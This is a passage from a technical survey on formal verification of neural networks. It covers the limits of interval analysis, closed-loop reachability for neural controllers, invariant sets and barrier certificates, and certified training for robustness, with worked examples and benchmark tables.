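Interval analysis puts the expression inside the outer ReLU in [-1, 1]. The ReLU reduces this interval to [0, 1], and subtracting the result from 1 gives [0, 1], which is the function's exact range. The extra neuron doesn't change the function, but it keeps the computed bound from exceeding 1.

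*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, interval analysis of the network gives the minimum and maximum of f over that box to within δ.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. It builds a separate network for each slice and clamps its output to the height of the slice, so interval analysis can lose at most δ/2 of precision per slice. Slices that lie clearly below or above the values of f on the box cause no loss. Only four slices can cause any loss, two near the minimum of f on the box and two near the maximum.

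The construction is impractical because it assembles each slice from small bumps placed on a grid and may need one for a large share of the boxes that the grid can form. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and only ten grid steps per input, there are about 500 million boxes. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network has to be and whether training could find it. They still conclude that if a trained network is good enough, an equally good one exists that interval analysis can certify, and that failure to find it means the chosen architecture was too small or the training was unsuccessful.

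*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, in which the network is chosen after the function and tolerance are fixed, because here the network is fixed first and the specification can be chosen to target its weak spot. The 2021 paper also proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, which is that interval analysis fails on some finite sets of well-separated points whatever the weights are.

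Tighter relaxations help only up to a point. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable. With several variables, even the best relaxation of single neurons cannot give exact bounds for some simple functions, however one builds the network. This result concerns functions that are convex, never decrease in any input and consist of flat pieces, such as the maximum of two inputs. An extra clamp would lower the bound on that maximum from 1.5 to 1 for the box used above, but exact analysis requires exact bounds for every box.

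*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that the barrier also applies to relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. Adding a moderate number of carefully designed neurons to the network overcomes it, as does dividing the inputs into convex regions and analysing each separately. The first method does not work for single-neuron relaxations, and the second requires more regions for them.

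These theorems do not settle whether the bounds on a particular trained network are tight enough for a safety proof. The positive theorem is about a different network, which nobody has built. The negative theorems show that some specification must fail, or that bounds cannot be exact everywhere, but a safety proof seldom needs exact bounds. For the original |x| network, intervals give [0, 2], which proves that the output stays below 3 but not that it stays below 1.5. Whether the bounds are tight enough depends on the weights, the inputs and the margin, so an engineer has to run the verifier to find out. The limits also apply only to a single relaxation used on its own, not to a verifier that can split every unstable neuron.

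### What flight code had and a network lacks

A dense layer has no small packs of variables, because every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs, and there is no way to tell from the weights which few matter. The verifier must therefore either relate every neuron to the whole input, as back-substitution does, or guess which neurons to treat together.

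A network's weights also lack recurring patterns like the digital filters in flight code, which a person can study once and then recognise throughout the program. The network's only recurring element is the activation function, and researchers already know the smallest convex set around a single ReLU. Progress since 2019 has therefore come largely from optimising the bounding lines and searching through cases, using graphics processors to handle many computations at once.

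Splitting a neuron helps to prove one property for one set of inputs, and the verifier has to start again after the network is retrained. The search therefore does not generalise in the way a new abstract domain did.

### Writing and checking the transformers

The small number of operations does limit how much a designer has to prove. Each operation has an *abstract transformer*, which is the analyser's version of it, such as the triangle for ReLU. The designer has to prove each transformer sound only once. For ReLU the proof took two lines of algebra. Functions such as sigmoid or softmax need longer proofs, which designers have usually worked out by hand.

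Researchers have begun to automate both the design of transformers and the proof that they are sound. Avaljot Singh and colleagues describe ProveSound in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025). A designer writes the rules of an analysis in a small special-purpose language, and ProveSound uses an automatic theorem prover to check that the rules are sound for networks of any architecture. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) has a language model propose the transformers. The system tests each proposal for soundness and, if the proposal fails, gives the model a measure of how far it was from being sound.

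Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, shows that language models can now write a whole verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, and it includes linear bounds, zonotopes and a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it, which is encouraging, but a false proof comes to light in the competition only when another tool finds a counterexample. A transformer that is correct on paper can also be implemented incorrectly. ACT looks for such faults by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results fall inside the computed bounds. This can expose an unsound transformer but cannot show that one is sound. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof whenever it declares that a property holds.

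## What happens to the bounds when the network controls a physical system?

Bounding a network's output takes one pass through its layers. A controller runs again in every control period, and each command changes the state that it reads next, so an analysis of the closed loop has to alternate between the network and the physics:

1. Enclose all possible states at the start of the period in a set.
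2. Bound the commands that the network can issue in those states.
3. Enclose everything the physical system can do while it receives those commands, including between control instants.
4. Check the result against the unsafe states, then start the next period from the set of states at the end of this one.

Much depends on what step 2 passes to step 3.

### Two correct bounds with a useless sum

Suppose the state is one number x, the physics adds the command to it, x := x + u, and the network computes u = −0.5x. Two neurons are enough for this network:

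u = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x).

Each period halves x. A starting range of [-1, 1] becomes [-0.5, 0.5], and after ten periods it is about a thousandth of its original width.

Interval analysis puts u in [-0.5, 0.5], which is the exact range of the network's output. Adding this to [-1, 1] gives [-1.5, 1.5]. The computed width grows by a factor of 1.5 every period. After ten periods, it has grown by a factor of about 58 and is 59,000 times the true width.

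The bound on the network is already exact, so tightening it cannot help. The sum reaches 1.5 only if x is 1 and u is 0.5, but the network outputs 0.5 only when x is -1. The analysis passes on only the range of u, so it allows for any controller whose commands stay in that range, including one that always pushes the state away from zero. This is the same loss as in X − 0.2 \* X, repeated in every period.

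The growth disappears if step 2 passes on u as a function of x. Substituting u = −0.5x into x + u gives 0.5x, which is exact. Most networks are not linear, so an analyser has to pass on a simple function plus an error. For x in [-r, r], enclosing each of the two neurons between straight lines, with slope α for the lower line, gives

u = −(0.25 + 0.5α)x ± 0.25r.

Adding x and taking the extremes shows that the next state lies within ±(1 − 0.5α)r.

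| What the analysis keeps about u | Growth factor per period | Width after ten periods, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Its range only | 1.5 | 58 |
| Lines with α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Lines with α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

These lines are loose. For any given x, they allow a range of commands half as wide as the network's whole output range. They still stop the growth because they preserve the tendency of u to fall as x rises.

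### How the tools keep the link

Differential equations usually describe the physics, so step 3 takes more than one addition. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify such systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools that took part this year, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four and NNV.

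- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physics. An ordinary zonotope adds up weighted noise symbols. A polynomial zonotope can also multiply them together, so it can describe curved sets.
- CROWN-Reach extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN. It computes linear bounds on the commands in terms of the state and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the physics.
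- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics.
- immrax combines interval methods or polytopes with linear bounds from CROWN. It assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per period.
- NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow extra linear constraints on the noise symbols. It relies on CORA for nonlinear physics.

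POLAR, which took part in neither of these two competitions, carries polynomials through the network as well as the physics.

When the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each one. Nonlinear functions are closer to linear on a small box, so the errors shrink. But splitting is a poor substitute for keeping the link between x and u. In the example above, an analysis that passes on only the range of u would need 58 boxes just to prevent growth over ten periods. With four state variables that behaved the same way, it would need about 11 million.

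Verification tools differ greatly in how many pieces they split the starting set into. To verify a controller for a single pendulum, NNV used 1,400 boxes and JuliaReach used 12.

### What the tools proved in 2025 and 2026

Both competitions used the same 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues do not give the size of every controller, but none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

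| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon (control periods) | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s (50) | Proved by all four tools |
| TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 | 5 or 20 s (10 or 20) | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s (50) | Proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 5 of 20, in nine networks | 10 s (10) | Proved for slower descents, violated for faster ones |
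| Single pendulum | 2 | | 1 s (20) | Proved by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | | 0.4 or 1 s (20) | One controller proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | | 2 s (20) | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s (30) | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s (50) | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s (40) | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s (30) | Proved for both controllers |
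| CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart | 4 | | 10 s (500) | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

The task in the quadrotor benchmark is to prove that the aircraft reaches a given height within five seconds and stays there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each of the six uncertain state variables was reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The controller has only about 9,000 parameters, whereas α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of a single pass through VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

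JuliaReach proved the safety condition for spacecraft docking, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target, after halving the range of starting velocities. The condition's nonlinearity, to which Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on this benchmark, therefore does not explain the failure by itself. The benchmark also leaves little room for loose bounds, because the fastest permitted start is 0.396 metres per second, less than 2% below the limit of 0.403 at the nearest starting point. CORA's computed set grew rapidly even though its simulations looked stable.

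Training also affected verification time. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same task, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The tools have solved hardly any new problems in two years. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report one more verified instance in 2025 than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 results as essentially unchanged from 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

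### Why faster control is harder to verify

CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds of motion must cover 500 control periods. If enclosing the set of possible states widened the bounds by 1% each period, they would be about 10% wider after ten periods and 145 times as wide after 500.

Faster control can make a system harder to verify, although engineers usually prefer it because the controller reacts to newer measurements. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. Earlier work divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into cells and calculated which cells it could reach from each cell in one control period. Raising the control rate reduced the area that this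 method could prove safe.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the cells are one metre wide and the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.1 metres per second. After one control period, some of the possible positions in the first cell have crossed into the next, so the analysis adds that whole cell to the computed set. In the following period, it assumes the aircraft could be anywhere in that cell, even at its far edge. The set therefore grows by one cell per period, which is one metre per second if the controller acts once a second and ten metres per second if it acts ten times a second.

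ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a bounded error. The formula describes a controller that acts continuously, so the analysis can use time steps of any convenient length. The aircraft may leave the cell during a step, so the formula has to hold over a region larger than the cell. They estimate this region from simulations, check whether the computed states stay inside it, and enlarge it if any fall outside.

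A proof for one control rate does not apply to another, and continuous control is not always safer than periodic control. In 2026, three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumes continuous control, found a run of the same network that violates the requirement.

### Better polynomials

Taylor polynomials can be very inaccurate when the set of states is wide, because they match a function's value and derivatives at only one point, usually the centre of the set. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate how far from that point a Taylor series still converges for the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±πi, so its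 Taylor series around 0 converges only for x between about -3.14 and 3.14. Outside that range, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

Chebyshev polynomials match the function at points spread across the whole interval, so they do not have this limit. On [-4, 4] the largest errors are:

| Degree of polynomial | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
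| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid itself only ranges from 0 to 1. The Taylor limit is lower for a steeper sigmoid, and it is lowest at the centre, where a controller that uses the sigmoid as a switch changes behaviour.

Xie and Alanwar used Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same polynomial-zonotope analysis. On TORA with the published starting set, the results agree to eight digits, but the choice matters for much larger starting sets. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version fails once the starting box is about 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version fails at 102 times. With a box 52 times as wide and a longer run, the Taylor version lasts for 32 control periods and the Chebyshev version for 40.

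At degree 4, the Chebyshev error bound can be 16 times tighter on a single function, but on three families of test systems the method handled starting sets only 7 to 22% wider. Xie and Alanwar attribute the gap to the wrapping effect, since their analysis puts the accumulated errors into an upright box at every step. They suggest replacing the upright box with Lohner's tilted axes.

### From a few seconds to all time

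Even a successful proof in ARCH-COMP covers at most 40 seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer observe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip.

Astrée has no such horizon, because it finds loop invariants by widening and needs a maximum operating time only for counters and similar variables. But it does not have to model the aircraft. Airbus engineers gave Astrée a range for each hardware input, and the analysis allowed the input to take any value in that range at every clock tick. These ranges were enough to rule out run-time errors. However, relying on them to prove a closed loop safe would be the mistake of bounding x and u separately.

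An abstract interpreter can at least include the network in its loop analysis. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, did this for a C program that uses a network's output to move a vehicle around a grid. When they assumed the network could return any value, they could not prove that the vehicle avoids obstacles. They then had the interpreter call a network analyser each time the loop analysis reached the network, and proved for most starting cells that the vehicle reaches its goal without a crash. They had to choose the program's abstract domain carefully, because if the network can return only move 1 or move 7, an interval includes every move from 1 to 7. The program contained all of the vehicle's physics, as simple moves on a grid, and its loop ran at most 50 times.

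Physical safety also requires a tighter invariant. A loose ellipse was good enough for Revol's filter because its values were so far from overflow, but in the docking problem an error of 2% can be too much.

One way to cover all time is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, explain how to prove this with a reachability calculation for only one control period. If the system starts anywhere in a set S, three conditions must hold:

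- At the end of the period, the state is in S again.
- During the period, the state never becomes unsafe.
- The controller uses only commands that the hardware permits.

By induction, the system then stays safe forever. In the example with u = −0.5x, S can be [-1, 1]. Separate bounds put the next state in [-1.5, 1.5], so the proof fails. The loosest lines in the table, with α = 0, put the next state in [-1, 1], which is just tight enough for the proof to succeed. Errors cannot build up over many periods because the analysis covers only one.

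The difficulty is finding S. It must contain the starting states, exclude the unsafe ones, and satisfy the three conditions everywhere, so it is often much larger than the small starting boxes in ARCH-COMP. If the states are divided into finitely many cells, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do, the analysis can search for S by adding reachable cells until there are no new ones. This search always ends without widening, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

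Another approach describes S by a formula. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If the system can never move from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive, it never becomes unsafe. A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles down. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. In the example, B = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate if every state outside [-1, 1] is unsafe, and x² is a Lyapunov function, since each period reduces it to a quarter. Astrée's ellipses for digital filters work the same way.

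Researchers usually don't know a suitable formula for a neural controller, so they train a second network to serve as the certificate and then try to verify that it meets the conditions. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had scaled this verification beyond simple linear controllers for continuous-time systems, and that some published work skipped it. Verification has progressed since then, with three tools solving the whole safety-certificate benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026.

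### Checking a network against a proved envelope

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, starts from an existing proof in control theory that any controller following a certain rule keeps the system safe forever. The rule, called a *control envelope*, lists the permitted commands in each state.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed. The gap is p metres and the closing speed is v metres per second. The car behind can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop closing the gap. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration if, one control period later, the gap will still be longer than the braking distance.

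Suppose the period is one second and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, at which the car needs 10 metres to brake. If the gap is 25 metres, the car may coast, because 15 metres will remain a second later. If the gap is 15 metres, it may not, because only 5 metres would remain.

VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone, which is that the network must output a permitted acceleration in every state where the gap is at least the braking distance. If the condition holds, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues transfers the safety proof from the envelope to the closed loop. The verifier doesn't have to track the system over time, because the envelope's proof already covers the physics.

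The question contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, replaces the nonlinear conditions with piecewise-linear ones and runs an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic checks it against the original conditions. A ReLU network is linear in the region around any such violation, so this exact check involves only the network's few inputs.

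Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 neurons. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and they tested eight. They assumed the other aircraft stays level, and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet. The corresponding ARCH-COMP benchmark, which uses smaller networks, covers a 4-foot range of heights and four exact descent rates.

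Two networks were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations each. In one violation, the pilot has been told to climb when the network switches the advisory to a descent, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Even the two safe networks failed in some situations where the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

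The method requires an envelope, which Teuber and colleagues could take from earlier work for collision avoidance. A network can also break the envelope's rule without causing an accident, since the rule may forbid some safe commands. The largest network they had verified had 270 neurons, although they note that this was large for a proof covering all of a network's inputs.

### How good is the model of the physics?

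All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the physical system. The models in ARCH-COMP are simple. In the airplane model, the mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1, and the network sets the forces on the airplane directly. The unicycle model includes a disturbance, but only of up to 0.0001.

Other work replaces the differential equations. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a standard step-by-step approximation of them. They explain how to add a bound on the approximation error, but don't include one. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep each later state linked to the initial state and can calculate the reachable set exactly. But they assume that a trained network approximates the physical system, so the exact result describes that network.

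| Method | Time covered | Assumption about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH-COMP tools | A fixed horizon | It follows the stated equations, with disturbances inside stated limits |
| Xie and Alanwar | A fixed number of steps | It follows a step-by-step approximation of the equations |
| Zhang and Xu | A fixed number of steps | It behaves like a trained network |
| Invariant sets, barrier certificates | Unlimited | It follows the equations everywhere in the set, at all times |
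| VerSAILLE | Unlimited | It follows the model used to prove the envelope, such as a front car at constant speed |

The usual way to allow for errors in the model is to add a disturbance. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe an idealised *nominal model* and add enough uncertainty to cover the real system's behaviour. Engineers can estimate how much uncertainty to add by comparing the model with measurements, but no finite number of measurements can prove that the real error never exceeds the estimate.

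Model error and loose bounds use up the same safety margin. Suppose the state in the earlier example follows x := x + u + d, where d is an unknown error. With the exact bound, the next state lies within ±(0.5 + |d|), so [-1, 1] remains invariant as long as |d| ≤ 0.5. With the zonotope bound, the proof works only for |d| ≤ 0.25, and with the lines for α = 0, it works only if d = 0.

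## What can engineers do when a property of a network cannot be proved?

A verifier can prove a property, return an input that violates it, or stop without deciding. A proof shows that the property holds for every input in the stated set. If the verifier returns a counterexample, an engineer can run the network on that input and see the violation, but somebody still has to judge whether the violation is an error.

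An engineer can't tell from an undecided result why the proof failed. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) gives three possible causes: the property may be false, an exact check may take too long, or the faster bounds may be too loose.

The Airbus engineers could trace an alarm to a single macro or function. When a verifier can neither prove nor disprove a property of a neural network, it returns only a bound that does not meet the required limit and perhaps a list of unsettled cases, such as "neuron 12 on, neuron 40 off". No particular line of code is at fault, and neuron 12 has no name or expected range. The engineer can still refine the analysis, change the network, or stop the network from acting where the proof fails.

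### Splitting the problem into cases

The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

limits a command to the range from 0 to 1. It outputs 0 for negative x, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 1.2 for x in [-1, 2]. This is true, but both neurons are unstable, and enclosing them between straight lines gives

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1),

where α is the slope of the second neuron's lower line. The best choice is α = 2/3, which still allows y to reach 4/3, so the property remains undecided.

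Branch and bound can split either the input range or one of the neurons:

| Case | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.33 |
| Input split: x in [-1, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| Input split: x in [0.5, 2] | 1 |
| Neuron split: first neuron off (x ≤ 0) | 0 |
| Neuron split: first neuron on (x ≥ 0) | 1 |

Either split proves the property. If the limit had been 0.9, no amount of splitting would have proved it, but the verifier could have found the counterexample x = 1.

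Larger networks need many splits, and each split can double the number of cases. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once gives more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. Verifiers therefore tend to split neurons when a network has many inputs. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2025, the developers of PyRAT describe splitting inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

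Splitting neurons always finishes eventually, at least in exact arithmetic, but automatic refinement for ordinary programs may run forever. Urban and Miné note that this sometimes happens with counterexample-guided refinement, which Microsoft has used on Windows device drivers.

When a search runs out of time, a moderately longer limit may not help much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, verified image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, then 100. For one training method, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs between accuracy and provability were best. These networks had been trained to be easy to verify, so the result may not hold for others.

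The Airbus partitioning directive also split the analysis into cases, but the engineers chose it because they understood the table lookup. Their reason applied wherever the program called the function, and it will still apply in the next version if the tables keep their spacing. A network verifier chooses its splits automatically, which saves the engineer this work, but the resulting list of cases doesn't show why the property holds.

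Input splits are easier to interpret, because a controller's inputs have names and units. If the unsettled boxes all lie at high closing speeds and short distances, the engineer at least knows where the proof is missing.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Engineers who cannot prove a property of a network can train a different one and make provability part of the training goal. Astrée's designers did not have this option, because they had to accept the flight-control code as Airbus had written it.

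Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For a classifier with two classes, a common loss is

ln(1 + exp(−m)),

where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The answer is correct if m is positive.

*Certified training* accounts for every permitted change to the input, such as any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value of an image. Ideally, the loss would use the smallest margin that any such change can produce, but computing that margin exactly would take too long. The training program instead uses a lower bound on it, usually from interval analysis, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss. If the lower bound is positive, the program has proved that the network classifies the training example correctly under every permitted change.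 Reducing the loss therefore favours networks that interval analysis can prove to be robust.

*Adversarial training* approaches the worst case from the other side. It searches for a harmful change and trains the network on the result. The search can miss the worst change, so it gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Here is how the numbers might look for one example:

| Margin used | Value of m | Loss |
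|---|---|---|
| On the unchanged input | 2 | 0.13 |
| On the worst input that an attack finds | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| On the true worst input | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Lower bound from interval analysis | -1 | 1.31 |

The network in this example is robust, but training on the interval bound alone would treat it as badly wrong. Recent methods therefore mix the two. MTL-IBP, where IBP stands for interval bound propagation, uses

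α × (certified loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss).

With α = 0.1 the mixture is 0.56, close to the true worst case. Another method, SABR, runs the interval analysis on a smaller box around the worst input that the attack found. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, so a low value does not prove that the property holds, and a verifier has to check the trained network.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

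Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. The first, called the teacher, had only adversarial training. The second, the student, learned to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gave on the unchanged ones, and its loss also included an interval bound. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the harder TinyImageNet:

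| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 tried |
| | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0 of 10 tried |
| | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | 0 of 10 tried |
| | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

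The first teacher withstood a strong attack on 72% of the images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training left this teacher's student with only about 3% of the images undecided, meaning that the attack failed but the verifier found no proof. But the student lost 9 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged images, and the student trained for the larger change lost 20.

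Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks, but their average lead over earlier published results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is only 0.37 points. Careful tuning of an older method can gain more. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for good settings of four existing methods. Their tuned MTL-IBP reached 30.7% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 27.7% in an earlier benchmark study. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, their tuned SABR reached 82.0% standard and 64.1% certified accuracy.

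Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the same images they used for the final test, a practice they call common in the field but clearly problematic. When they chose the CIFAR-10 settings again using separate images, the results were worse in almost every case.

For the larger change, they found that progress had stalled. Plain interval training, the oldest of the four methods, was still among the best choices, and every method ended up near 35% certified accuracy. SortNet, a different architecture that limits how much the outputs can change when the inputs change, reaches 40.4%, but it falls well behind for the smaller change. Baader and colleagues proved that there are networks that are both accurate and easy for interval analysis to certify, but training has not come close to finding them on these images.

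### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds can, surprisingly, produce a network with lower certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network to recognise handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. Training with intervals gave 86.8% certified accuracy, while the much tighter CROWN bounds gave 70.2%.

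A perfect training procedure would provably never do worse with a strictly tighter bounding method, so the trouble lies in how training searches for weights. Training repeatedly computes the slope of the loss and moves the weights slightly downhill, and tight bounds can make that slope misleading.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x in [-1, 1]. The true minimum of y is 1 for any weight w up to 1. DeepPoly chooses its lower line by comparing areas, and the choice flips at w = 0. Its lower bound on y is 1 if w is at most 0, and w if w is slightly above 0. Suppose training tries to raise this bound from w = 0.1, where it is 0.1. The slope there is positive, so following it increases w, even though reducing w to 0 would raise the bound to 1.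 The interval bound is exact in this case and has no such jump.

Jovanović et al. identify a second problem, that tighter bounds often change in complicated ways when the weights change slightly. Balauca et al. reduce both problems by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights. In one of their comparisons, this raised certified accuracy with DeepPoly from 90.0% to 91.9%, slightly above the 91.2% from ordinary interval training. The methods that Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. treated as the state of the art in 2026 still rely on intervals.

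The method that gives the tightest bounds when checking a finished network may be a poor choice for training it. Astrée's designers never faced this problem, because the program they checked did not change in response to the analysis.

### Training controllers on sets of states

Robustness of an image classifier concerns one pass through the network, whereas the training loss for a controller can include the closed loop. At each training step, Chaudhury and colleagues use CROWN to bound the states that the system can reach over the whole manoeuvre. Their loss penalises bounds that overlap an obstacle, stay far from the goal, or are large.

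One example is a unicycle model that has to pass two obstacles and reach a goal in 24 steps. With a linear controller, the simulated runs avoided the obstacles but the computed bounds overlapped them, so the proof failed. A network with layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons produced bounds narrow enough to clear both obstacles. This proves that the model's states are safe at each of the 24 steps, but the proof does not cover the motion between steps.

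Another test compared two controllers, one trained with a high weight on the penalty for the size of the bounds and the other with a low weight. They behaved almost identically, but the bounds for the high-weight controller were much tighter. Training for provability seems to have hardly reduced performance here, unlike with the image classifiers. The evidence is a single small example, and the model contains no disturbance.

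Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller to have an invariant set by penalizing changes in the bounds between consecutive steps late in the run. After training, the bounds at step 23 lay inside those at step 22, which proves that the set at step 22 is invariant. That set is 5.5 units long and the goal region is 1 unit long, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside the goal region.

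Other researchers apply the penalty to the commands. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) passes a zonotope of inputs through a classifier and trains it to keep the set of outputs small, so that a fast verifier can check the classifier without splitting. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends this to controllers that learn from rewards. The method encloses all the measurements that sensor errors could produce, computes the resulting set of commands, and penalises its width. The resulting controllers remained verifiable with input errors up to nine times as large as controllers from standard training could tolerate. This kind of training probably explains why CORA could verify one of the two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP so much faster than the other.

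A narrow set of commands is not always desirable, though, because a network that outputs 0 in every state has the narrowest possible set but never steers anything back on course. Wendl and colleagues balance the penalty against the reward, and can also penalise uncertainty in the predicted future reward. Chaudhury and colleagues' method deals with the problem more directly by putting the penalty on the reachable states, since a useful correction makes the next set of states smaller.

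When training on reachable sets, an untrained controller can produce sets so large that the loss gives no useful guidance. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports that training becomes unstable over long horizons or with large uncertainties, and it uses a curriculum that starts with easier problems. Certified training of classifiers takes a similar approach when it gradually increases the permitted change.

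### Working backwards from the target

All these methods compute forward from the starting states. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts this with computing a *backward reachable set* by working backward in time from a target set.

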